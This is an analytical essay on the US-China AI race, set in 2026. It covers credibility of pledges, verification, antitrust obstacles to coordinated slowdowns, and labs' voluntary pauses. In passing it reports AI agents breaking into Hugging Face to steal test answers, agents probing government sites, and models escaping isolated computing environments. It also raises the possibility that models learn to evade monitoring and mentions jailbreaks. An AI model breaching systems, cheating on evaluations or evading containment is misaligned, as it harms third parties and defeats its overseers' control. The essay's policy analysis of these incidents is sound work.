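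Some groups knew that the threshold was 150 tokens and that missing it would cost each player €15. Others knew the threshold but knew only that the loss would be between €10 and €20. A third set knew the loss but knew only that the threshold was between 100 and 200 tokens, and a fourth knew neither exactly. Most groups that knew the threshold reached it, even when they were unsure how large the loss would be, but cooperation collapsed in the groups that didn't know it.

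A short calculation shows why. Suppose a group is about to contribute exactly 150 tokens, and one player considers keeping a token worth €1. If the threshold is certain to be 150, keeping it costs the player €15. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 200, keeping the token raises the chance of disaster by only about one percentage point, which costs 15 cents on average. Every player can make the same calculation. If the range is only ten tokens wide, keeping the token costs €1.50 on average, so contributing is worthwhile again. Barrett and Dannenberg found such a dividing line in a second experiment in 2014, in which groups often avoided the disaster when the range was narrow but hardly ever when it was wide. Reducing uncertainty slightly may therefore achieve nothing until the range is narrow enough.

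An AI laboratory deciding whether to train a somewhat larger model faces a similar choice. If everyone knew that models above a certain size would escape control, nobody would gain by training one. But if that threshold could be anywhere in a wide range, each increase in size brings a definite commercial gain and a small additional risk, most of which falls on other people.

The experiment differs from an AI race in several ways, though. Its players couldn't win anything from one another, whereas a state may accept some risk of disaster to avoid losing. Ten players contributed to a single total, while one careless laboratory could cause an AI disaster even if all the others were cautious. But if only two states are racing, each bears half of the shared harm instead of a tenth, so each has more reason to be careful. The players also believed the threshold the experimenters announced. If an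 American laboratory announced that models become dangerous just above the size of its own best one, a Chinese laboratory might not believe it.

### What players do in simulated races

Simulations let researchers watch people deal with several kinds of uncertainty at once. *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) introduces Breakwater, a game RAND developed for this purpose. RAND describes its findings so far as "initial observations". That caution is sensible for a new game, because researchers can learn from a few sessions how a crisis might begin but not how likely one is.

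In an earlier set of RAND exercises, players advised the US government on how to respond to news about AGI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that their advice depended on how much time they thought the government had. Players who believed that AGI gave a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. This fits the models, in which states take more risks when they believe the race is decisive. But the players chose their own beliefs about AGI, and people who generally favor tough policies may also be quicker to see a first-mover advantage.

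In Intelligence Rising, a game that usually has four teams playing governments and technology companies, a race generally develops between the companies. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that, according to the game's developers, the teams playing companies often emphasize safety to governments but give it less priority internally. Governments in the game that think they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying radically transformative AI. The race models omit this danger because a competitor that is behind can only cut corners or accept defeat.

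Openness about intentions can fail too. *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* (Swaine, 2026) describes a closed-door crisis simulation with American and Chinese teams. The American team thought it was signaling restraint, but the Chinese team saw preparations for combat. An American team playing against other Americans might never have discovered this misunderstanding, so who plays China matters a lot in a game like Breakwater.

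The designers of these games decide how fast AI advances and what each side can see, so they could run a proper test. They could give many groups the same scenario, show half of them an accurate estimate of the rival's capability, and record how much each group spends on safety and how often it attacks. With enough groups, this would show whether knowing a rival's capability makes players more reckless, and whether that effect changes when the race is more decisive. The result would still be about players who know that nobody will die, but it would test the models' central claim much more directly than four stories from the Cold War.

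### Which uncertainty to reduce

Most of these results are compatible, because they concern different things that a state might not know.

| What states are unsure about | Effect of reducing the uncertainty | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| A rival's capability | Calms the race, or makes it more reckless | Calms it when luck matters a lot or the gap proves wide. Makes it more reckless when the race is decisive and the states prove to be close |
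| How far a lead improves the chance of winning | Usually makes the race more reckless | Applies when states learn that a small lead is enough. Learning that the outcome is mostly luck would calm them |
| Whether anyone can build superintelligence | Little direct effect on whether to pause | Changes if racing has large costs or benefits of its own |
| Where the danger begins | Calms the race | The remaining range has to be narrow, and both sides have to believe it |
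| How bad a disaster would be | Little effect | Changes if states learn that it would be worse, or less bad, than they thought |
| Whether the rival will hold back | Calms the race | The rival has to mean it, and mutual restraint has to be better than racing alone |
| Future access to chips | Probably reduces the incentive to build domestic chips | Applies to dependable sales. A dependable ban has the opposite effect |

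The first and fourth rows conflict in practice. Suppose an American laboratory found that models above a certain size learned to evade its monitoring, and Washington told Beijing through the new channel for AI incidents. Chinese laboratories would learn something about where the danger begins, but also that an American laboratory had trained a model of that size. In a close and decisive race, that could make them hurry. The two governments could reduce this problem by reporting the kind of failure and the test that revealed it, but not the model's size or general performance. They would lose some of the benefit, because the other side needs to know the size to know where to stop.

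## Can a government's promise on AI be believed?

An incident report sent through the new US-China channel is useful only if the receiving government believes it. The same is true of a threat to cut off chips and of a promise to go no further. Researchers have tested what makes people believe such statements, mostly by surveying Americans.

### Experiments on threats and assurances

*Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, 2021) describes a March 2018 experiment in which 1,028 American adults imagined advising their government in a crisis set in 2025. China demands sovereignty over the Senkaku Islands, which Japan administers. It threatens to put pressure on nearby American forces if Washington refuses, and promises peaceful relations if Washington agrees. The researchers randomly varied which country had the stronger forces in the region, and whether China,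 after an earlier deal with Vietnam over other islands, had kept to it for five years or pressed Vietnam for more.

| What respondents read | Belief in China's threat (5-point scale) | Belief in China's assurance (5-point scale) | Willingness to resist (4-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| China has the stronger forces | +0.40 | −0.18 | −0.18 |
| China kept its deal with Vietnam | No effect | +0.34 | −0.29 |

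Greater strength made China's threat more believable and its assurance less so, but the effect on the threat was larger, so a stronger China was more likely to get its way. But the typical respondent thought China only as likely as not to carry out its threat, so strength could still make the threat much more believable. Cebul and colleagues point out that when a threat is already believable, more strength might mainly weaken the assurance. The threat of chip controls is probably already believable, since Beijing has little reason to doubt that Washington can cut off its best chips. A bigger American lead would add little to that threat but would make it harder to believe that Washington would stop there.

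Keeping one past deal strengthened the assurance without weakening the threat. But in the scenario where China pressed Vietnam for more, it had also behaved more aggressively, so respondents may have been reacting to the aggression rather than the broken promise. A survey of 1,515 American adults in May 2024 separated the two. Everyone read about a large future military buildup by China or Japan, and some were also told that it broke an earlier commitment to peace. That information lowered belief in China's future commitments by 0.40 points on a four-point scale, and in Japan's by 0.16. It didn't clearly make people less willing to work with either government, which is encouraging for AI talks between countries that accuse each other of breaking promises elsewhere.

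Quek's experiment on the four kinds of signal asked about a threat of war. These are the average credibility scores, on a scale from 0 to 6:

| Signal | Cost of 0 | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tying hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment cost | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible cost | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

Reducible costs and tied hands did about equally well at the highest cost. Reducible costs improved the most, partly because they started lowest. The wording of each description probably affected the scores, since signals that cost nothing should be equally convincing whatever their type, but scores in the first column range from 3.11 to 4.45. Comparisons within a row are therefore safer than comparisons between rows. Installment costs rose only from 4.00 to 4.35, a gain that could be due to chance. It may have been small because people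 discount payments that a government has only promised to make.

### Observers who already distrust the sender

Some people are much harder to reassure than others. *The Price of Peace* (Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun, 2019) reports two survey experiments on the American public about the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Costly signals mostly changed the minds of those who needed reassurance least, so opinions moved further apart.

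Officials' starting beliefs can affect decisions even when everyone weighs evidence correctly. In the game of holding back, a state would hold back only if it saw at least a two-in-three chance that the other would too. Suppose a signal is twice as likely to come from a restrained government as from an aggressive one. An official who put the chance of restraint at 60 percent should now put it at 75 percent, which is above the threshold. One who started at 20 percent should move only to 33 percent. To persuade the second official, the signal would have to be eight times as likely to come from a restrained government.

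But people believe signs of hostility more readily than signs of conciliation. In *Quick on the Draw*, a survey experiment on a representative sample of Americans, respondents took the mobilization of a small part of an army as convincing evidence of hostility, but did not see the withdrawal of even a large part as conciliatory. Some Chinese commentators reacted similarly to the offer of H200 chips, calling it a Trojan horse.

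*How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?* (Bell and Quek, 2025) reports parallel surveys in the United States and China in early 2020 and mid-2023. The surveys prompted people to consider reasons to feel less threatened, such as trade ties, nuclear weapons, the difference between offensive and defensive arms, and the other side's own fear. None of these prompts easily reduced the sense of threat. A survey prompt is a much weaker form of reassurance than an inspection or a kept promise, and the public doesn't negotiate with rival governments. Still, the result suggests that a government shouldn't expect to reassure its rival by explaining itself better.

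### Would voters punish a broken promise?

Patell and Guest doubted that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and the evidence is mixed. Levy and colleagues (2015), in *Commitment and Consistency in Audience Costs Theory*, reasoned that voters who want consistent leaders should punish them for breaking a promise to stay out of a conflict, not only for making empty threats. Americans in their survey experiment did disapprove more of a president who broke such a promise, but a replication published in 2023 did not find the effect.

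Even the original result is about a president who takes the country into a fight it was supposed to avoid, not one who wins a commanding lead in AI without fighting.

### Rules, laws and treaties

If voters won't hold a government to its word, laws and institutions might. They differ in who can undo them and how quickly.

| Device | Who can undo it in the United States | How fast |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | The president or official who made it | At once |
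| Executive rule | The agency, or the president through the agency | Days, or at once if officials stop enforcing it |
| Statute | Congress with the president, or Congress alone by overriding a veto | Usually months or years, but a president can use any waiver the law allows at once |
| Treaty | In practice, the president | Often three to six months after giving notice |
| Verified limit | Whoever controls the site and can expel the inspectors | At once, but the other side notices |

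The 132-page rule on overseas data centers from November 2026 has legal force, but the way Commerce made it does not protect it from a quick reversal. Johnson reported that the department issued it without notice or public comment, under a 2018 export control law. The same law would let the department withdraw it the same way. The department stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule with just a press release.

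Congress has considered three ways to tie the administration's hands on chips:

- **The GAIN AI Act** would make chipmakers offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China. The Senate put a version in its annual defense bill in 2025, but Congress left it out of the final text that December.
- **The Chip Security Act**, which lawmakers introduced in May 2025, would require exported chips to have some means of verifying their location.
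- **The AI OVERWATCH Act** would give two congressional committees 30 days to review licenses for sales of advanced chips to China, and Congress could then block a sale. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in January 2026.

The last bill would bind a president less than it might seem. A president who had approved a sale could veto a resolution against it, and Congress would need two-thirds of both houses to override the veto. A statute also depends on the executive to enforce it. In 2024 Congress required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the American market, but Trump repeatedly postponed enforcement in 2025.

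All three bills would make American pressure more dependable, but none would help a president promise restraint. An outright ban without a waiver would also make it harder to offer Beijing anything in return for concessions.

The table lists these devices from weakest to strongest. A treaty counts as stronger than a statute because another country has a stake in it and can respond to a breach, not because it is harder to leave. Two-thirds of the Senate must approve a treaty, but presidents have withdrawn from treaties on their own. The United States gave six months' notice before leaving the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019. Six months might be long enough for a rival to change its military plans, but it is far too short to build a chip industry. Such notice would therefore give little protection to a country that had given up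 its own chips in return for guaranteed American ones.

### The Iran nuclear deal

The 2015 Iran deal shows how a bargain can bind one side much more tightly than the other. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program and international inspections, and the United States and other powers lifted or suspended sanctions. *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't* (Pauly, 2024) uses the Iranian negotiations to study how believable assurances, as well as threats, make coercion succeed.

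Barack Obama never submitted the Iran nuclear deal to the Senate as a treaty. Many of the American sanctions were set by statute, and he could only suspend them through waivers that each administration had to keep renewing. The laws that had made the sanctions credible therefore also made it hard to trust that relief would last. In March 2015, forty-seven Republican senators warned Iran's leaders in an open letter that the next president could revoke an agreement "with the stroke of a pen". Donald Trump withdrew from the deal in May 2018, although international inspectors had reported that Iran was keeping within the nuclear limits.

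The automatic return of UN sanctions protected the other countries from an Iranian breach, but Iran had no comparable protection from an American one. Its main remedy was to exceed the deal's limits itself, which it started doing in 2019. When the United States tried to bring the UN sanctions back in 2020, most of the Security Council refused to recognize the attempt because it had left the deal. Britain, France and Germany triggered the automatic return in August 2025, and the sanctions were back in force a month later.

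An AI agreement with the same structure would give Beijing good reason to worry. If China accepted inspections of its data centers in return for chip licenses, a later U.S. president could stop issuing licenses after the inspectors had learned where the data centers were and how they worked. Making each month's access depend on that month's chip deliveries would reduce that danger. An automatic penalty would also have to apply to both governments.

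Libya is another discouraging precedent. Cebul and colleagues recount that Muammar Gaddafi sought and received American assurances against regime change before dismantling his nuclear program. In 2011 the United States joined a military intervention against his government.

### What inspectors could check

Some limits are easy to break in secret, and the less likely a breach is to be discovered, the larger the penalty needed to deter it. Suppose a state would gain 50 from a forbidden training run. If others were certain to find out, a penalty of 50 would be enough to deter it. If they had only a 40 percent chance of finding out, the penalty would have to be 125. Three independent checks, each with a 40 percent chance of catching a breach, would together catch it 78 percent of the time and reduce the penalty needed to 64.

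Mauricio Baker and colleagues (2025) proposed this kind of layering in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, which describes six largely independent approaches. One uses security features built into AI chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programs. The proposals cover only AI development and deployment that uses thousands of high-end chips. Baker and colleagues also say some of the technology doesn't exist yet or still needs serious testing.

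Governments could verify some promises about chips with existing methods. Satellites can find very large data centers, and inspectors could count the chips inside and compare serial numbers with sales records. These checks would help verify a limit on the number of chips at a country's declared sites. They wouldn't reveal an undeclared site that looked like an ordinary warehouse, or show what the chips were computing. A promise not to train a certain kind of model is therefore much harder to verify than a promise not to exceed a certain number of chips.

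In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Ben Harack and colleagues (2025) compared several possible agreements under deliberately conservative assumptions. They argue that governments' ability to reach an agreement may depend on whether they can verify it. That seems right for limits on training, where cheating could bring a large advantage. Verification matters less for a hotline, which is worth having even if each side expects the other to withhold some information.

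### How far China can bind itself

China has no independent court or opposition party that would stop its government from breaking a promise, but breaking one may still hurt the government at home. In October 2025, Takei, Moon and Imada (*Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, 2026) asked 1,404 American adults about an unnamed country in a dispute over a US military base. Some read that the country's leader threatened to remove the base by force and then did nothing, while others read that the leader never made a threat.

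Respondents expected the empty threat to lower the leader's approval at home by 27 percentage points in a democracy and 30 in a dictatorship. The threat also raised the share who expected an attack, by 22 points for a democracy and 24 for a dictatorship. Neither difference between the two kinds of government was statistically significant. Americans, at least, don't seem to assume that a dictator can bluff without consequences. Takei and colleagues also cite experiments in China that suggest its leaders do face consequences for bluffing. But this evidence is about threats, and a public that dislikes weakness might well forgive a leader who broke a promise of restraint.

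Beijing can also influence how its public sees a retreat. Researchers who ran an experiment during the trade war found that de-escalation did less damage to the Chinese government's public standing when it was presented as a win, according to a summary on the University of Hong Kong's *Faculty members* page. The United States could undermine that effort by presenting the outcome as its own win, even if the Americans had backed down. An American president who wants a bargain on AI to last might therefore do well not to boast about it.

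China has the advantage in continuity. The American presidential elections of 2016, 2020 and 2024 each put a different party in the White House, while Xi has led China throughout. An election is less likely to replace him with a leader who has different aims, but a leader who stays in office can still change course. At the White House in September 2015, Xi said that China did not intend to militarize the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea. By 2018, according to American officials, China had placed missiles there. Beijing called its deployments defensive.

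When one leader rules for a long time, a reputation for keeping promises may also attach to the leader more than to the country. Cebul and colleagues cite research finding that this is more likely when the leader dominates the relevant policy. If Xi kept a promise on AI for ten years, Washington would learn a good deal about Xi but less about his successor, and China has no fixed date for a succession.

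### Testing the summit pledges

Nearly all the AI pledges of 2026 are statements, the weakest device in the ranking, but they differ in how easily others could notice a breach.

| Pledge | What others could observe | Who would detect a breach | What a breach would cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A US-China dialogue on AI | Whether officials meet | Anyone | Some embarrassment and the loss of a contact |
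| A channel for AI incidents | Whether messages arrive, but not which incidents a government keeps quiet | Intelligence agencies, journalists or laboratory staff | Little, until the governments define an incident |
| Humans involved in military decisions that use AI | Published doctrine and some exercises, but seldom the software | Intelligence agencies, perhaps only after an attack | Unclear, since neither government has announced a penalty |
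| Xi's call to keep AI under human control | Almost nothing, without a definition of control | Nobody could say for certain | Almost nothing |

Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the military pledge would work. Bessent's several versions weaken it further, because a government accused of breaking one could say it had agreed to another. Competition also makes larger promises hard to believe. Sarah Kreps told ABC News (*Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026) that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but that aggressive joint action is very difficult because both have also said AI is valuable for global competition. Trump had said earlier that month, "Whoever wins with AI wins".

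The dialogue is the easiest pledge to check and requires the least of either government. It could still be useful, because keeping small promises is one way to build a reputation for restraint, and such a reputation made assurances more believable in the experiment by Cebul and colleagues.

The incident channel needs more work, since silence could mean that nothing has gone wrong or that somebody is hiding an incident. The two governments could start with incidents likely to become public anyway. If an American laboratory announced in March that it had lost control of a model in January, Beijing could check whether Washington had reported it at the time. Each such case would give Beijing a little evidence about whether Washington's silence in other months meant that nothing had gone wrong.

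## How AI companies respond to a vague or shifting government line

Government policy affects an AI race largely through what companies do, because they decide how long to test a model and when to release it. Washington also depends on them for information, since it can tell Beijing about a loss of control only if the American laboratory involved reports it. When policy is unclear, a company might wait for rules before spending money, which sounds cautious but can delay safety work. It might instead hurry to release a model before the rules arrive. It might also want to slow down together with its competitors but fear that the agreement would be illegal, or worry that the government will punish it for being careful.

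### Waiting and rushing

The usual complaint about vague rules comes from businesses that use AI. In *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*, Tomkowitz (2026) objected on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce to New York City bills that would make companies comply with standards nobody had written yet. Tomkowitz argued that businesses can't reasonably estimate the cost of complying with such standards. The Chamber is a business lobby and disliked the bills for other reasons too. Its main worry was that businesses would adopt AI more slowly, which is a separate issue from how carefully laboratories build it.

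A laboratory might put off safety spending for the same reason. Suppose a testing system costs $10 million, and there is an even chance that next year's rules will require a different one at the same price. Building now costs $15 million on average and waiting costs $10 million, but a laboratory that waits will train its models for a year without the system.

Rushing a release makes sense if the government is likely to treat existing products more leniently than new ones. The November rule on overseas data centers did so by giving a grace period to operators already serving Chinese companies. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that calls for new restrictions on AI were building as the balance of power in Washington was about to shift. A laboratory expecting a stricter Congress in January would have a reason to release its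 next model in December. There is little evidence so far that any laboratory has done this, and in late 2026 the two best-known American laboratories announced delays.

### Agreeing to slow down

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. That month, senior employees of several leading laboratories signed a statement about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI research. Experts cited by Fortune (2026) say no company can credibly slow down alone because less cautious rivals would gain ground.

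On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a three-step plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). In the first step, he committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. In the second, AI companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. The third would extend coordination to authoritarian governments. Amodei warned that parts of the second step were legally difficult because American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and he asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

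OpenAI's Sam Altman replied the same day that he welcomed federal safety requirements, but that "we do not believe we need to wait for an anti-trust exemption". A laboratory doesn't need an exemption for steps it can take by itself, such as testing its models for longer. But Amodei's request was about agreements between competitors, such as a promise to hold back a larger model as long as a competitor does the same.

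Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies that make them. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they allege that Amodei's essay and the public replies from Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis amounted to an illegal agreement that would make their subscriptions less valuable. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, adds that the plaintiffs object to companies substituting "collective restraint for individual accountability", not to each company slowing down on its own. The plaintiffs will have to show that public expressions of support were an agreement. But private plaintiffs who win an antitrust case can collect three times their losses, so even a doubtful case could discourage companies from putting limits in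 writing.

Lawyers disagree about how much antitrust law forbids. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, thinks it might prevent a coordinated pause. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, sees more room for joint safety work than one would expect from the debate over a waiver. Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, favor a bill to protect companies that work together on AI security.

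*AI & Antitrust* (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026) surveyed a panel of antitrust experts but does not report how many replied. Most opposed a formal antitrust exemption but thought guidance would help, such as a letter in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it would challenge their plan. One warned that industries have often used safety as a cover for standards that reduce competition. Another cited a Supreme Court case, *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), that arguably stops the authorities from weighing benefits such as safety against harm to competition. The engineers in that case had defended a ban on competitive bidding by saying it protected the public. If this reading is right, guidance could probably clear the sharing of test methods but would have more trouble clearing a limit on how fast companies improve their models, because the main benefit of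 such a limit is safety.

The administration has been skeptical of AI companies' requests for an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for regulation while seeking permission to agree on limits, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. By October the administration was calling their request for a broad exemption "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. This suspicion is reasonable, because a limit on the pace of development agreed among the leading companies could also protect them from newcomers. Some senators, meanwhile, had tried to add an exemption to the annual defense bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026).

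The administration's position on a broad exemption is therefore fairly clear, but companies know much less about which smaller agreements it would tolerate. Guidance could settle that without a new law.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The best-known case of a company being penalized for its caution is Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk.

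Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts and got opposite results. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court upheld another, which the Pentagon had made under a different law, by a vote of 2–1. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

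The government understandably worries that a developer with strong views about a military operation might change how its model behaves partway through, when commanders are relying on it. One can also argue that elected officials should decide, within the law, how the military uses its tools. In Anthropic's favor, suppliers can ordinarily set conditions on what they sell, and a government that dislikes the conditions can buy from someone else, which is a milder step than labeling the supplier a risk.

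Other companies can learn from this dispute that it is dangerous to restrict what the military does with a model, but not that the government would punish them for spending another month on tests. Anthropic delayed training and let in outside evaluators after the dispute began, so the designation doesn't seem to have made it less cautious. But Anthropic had chosen this fight, and a company that depended more on government contracts might have reacted differently.

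The lack of a shared standard for risk also gives companies reason to worry. In June 2026 Amazon told the government about a way to "jailbreak" a model, or get around its safeguards, and export controls on Anthropic eventually followed. According to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026), government and industry had not agreed on how serious a jailbreak had to be to cause alarm, and one person familiar with the matter thought such a standard might have averted the controls. Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*, writes that the government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted access to OpenAI's.

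In this case the government was reacting to a safety problem, so the threat of losing three weeks of sales should encourage companies to test more. But a company that doesn't know which flaws will trigger a ban also has a reason to keep quiet about the ones it finds. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that by September the administration had an AI security framework it declined to publish, and that groups on the left and right had jointly asked for its release. Publishing it would let companies report minor flaws without fearing a ban.

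### Slowing down without a rule

OpenAI has twice stopped some of its most important work without any law requiring it. In August 2026 it announced a two-week pause in some training. It also introduced monitors meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of worrying behavior. Staff must pause the training run or test if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, according to Fortune (2026).

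The second pause came after agents probed government sites in unexpected ways, as KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reported. It covered training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models and lasted from September 20 to October 1, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk*. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI now monitors most uses of its models inside and outside the company, after learning in July that isolated computing environments could not contain them. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* puts the additional computing power at 20 percent during development.

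On September 29, while OpenAI's training was still on hold, Trump gathered technology executives at the White House. Six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House was considering whether to make the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, so companies could not tell how long it would stay voluntary.

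In August, Anthropic said its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehavior that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On November 30, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. He said no security incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial", given that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic would also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to research more capable successors.

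These examples show that companies will give up weeks even when no federal rule requires it, though none has given up a year. OpenAI also had ordinary business reasons to stop, since a company whose agents break into other people's systems can expect lawsuits and lost customers.

On the same day as Amodei's disclosure, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change as safety improved. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI left undecided what the first limit would be and how a developer would pass it, but suggested measuring progress partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

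Anthropic's Jared Kaplan answered on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Laboratories could stay within a perplexity limit and keep improving their models through reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Shared figures also show each laboratory how close its rivals are. In the race model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, that knowledge makes developers more reckless when the race is close and decisive. It would therefore help to agree on the limit before publishing many more figures.

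### What a company's restraint tells others

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, was an early attempt to treat companies' release decisions as costly signals. It applied the four kinds of signal that Quek distinguished to AI. For example, a public promise to test models ties a company's hands, and money spent on test facilities is a sunk cost. One of its case studies compared OpenAI with Anthropic, which had given up early sales by holding back its first Claude model until after ChatGPT came out. OpenAI had described its safety testing of GPT-4 in detail, but the rush that followed ChatGPT drew attention away from it.

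CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* adds that companies may not think about these costs as governments do, and that signals are stronger when government and industry send them together. In 2026 the two have often sent conflicting signals. An official in Beijing can learn something about Anthropic from its delay, but Trump's advice to press ahead is better evidence of what Washington would do with a lead.

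The recent examples also differ in how much they would convince a skeptical competitor.

| Action | Cost to the company | What would make it a stronger signal |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pauses | Weeks of work, already lost | Pausing at a published warning level, before anything goes wrong |
| Anthropic's six-week delay | At least six weeks of its position in the race | Confirmation by outsiders that training could have started on time |
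| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Up to two weeks for each frontier model | A penalty for skipping it, since Anthropic calls it experimental |
| Outside evaluators | Staff time and the risk of bad publicity | A right to publish findings, and consequences for ignoring them |
| OpenAI's proposed limits | Nothing yet | A number, an outside check and a deposit that violators lose |
| Anthropic's perplexity figures | Some information given to competitors | A promise to keep publishing when the results are unwelcome |

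A pause after an accident is weak evidence of good intentions because a careless company might need one too. Anthropic's delay would be stronger evidence if it was as voluntary as Amodei says, but outsiders can't easily distinguish it from a delay caused by a chip shortage.

Outside evaluators could help with this. OpenAI began a trial with four outside groups in November, and its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules for publication and for settling disputes. Amodei's model for this arrangement is bank supervision, but Karpf (2026) objects in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors are effective because the government can impose serious penalties. Karpf also notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's public share sale. OpenAI has also begun writing safety cases, structured arguments that a training run is acceptably safe, but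 its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes them as an aspiration.

### Pledges backed by penalties

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a short race in which companies can follow precautions or skip them to move faster. Companies can also choose whether to make a safety pledge, but face a penalty if they break it. The model uses evolutionary game theory, in which players copy whatever has been working for others.

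In a simplified version of the race, two companies compete for a prize of 100. A company that skips precautions is 1.5 times as fast, so it beats a careful rival and earns 1.5 times as much over the same period, but it may ruin its project and get nothing. Two companies that behave alike split the winnings, and a careful company facing a careless one gets nothing.

| Chance of ruin from skipping precautions | Each, if both are careful | Each, if both are careless | A careless company facing a careful one |
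|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 | 60 | 120 |
| 50% | 50 | 37.5 | 75 |
| 80% | 50 | 15 | 30 |

At 80 percent, neither company gains by cutting corners if the other is careful. At 50 percent, both would be better off if they were both careful, but each does better by cutting corners whatever the other does. At 20 percent, the companies prefer the risk, and a fine large enough to stop them from taking it would leave each with 50 instead of 60. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation.

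Suppose the two can sign a pledge that binds only if both sign, with a fine of 30 for breaking it. At 50 percent, keeping the pledge is worth 50 and breaking it is worth 75 − 30, or 45. If either refuses to sign, both are careless and get 37.5 each, so both sign and keep the pledge. At 20 percent, neither signs and nobody pays a fine. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) reports the same pattern in the full model. Penalties limited to broken pledges greatly reduced unsafe behavior when it was harmful, without suppressing useful risk-taking.

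The conditions are hard to meet because either the other companies or an institution must detect a broken pledge and impose the fine. The example also includes only the companies' own losses. If a careless laboratory could cause a disaster for everyone, a 20 percent risk would be intolerable, but both companies would still prefer it and neither would sign a purely voluntary pledge. The example also assumes that the careful company gets nothing even when its rival's project fails, which exaggerates the pressure to cut corners.

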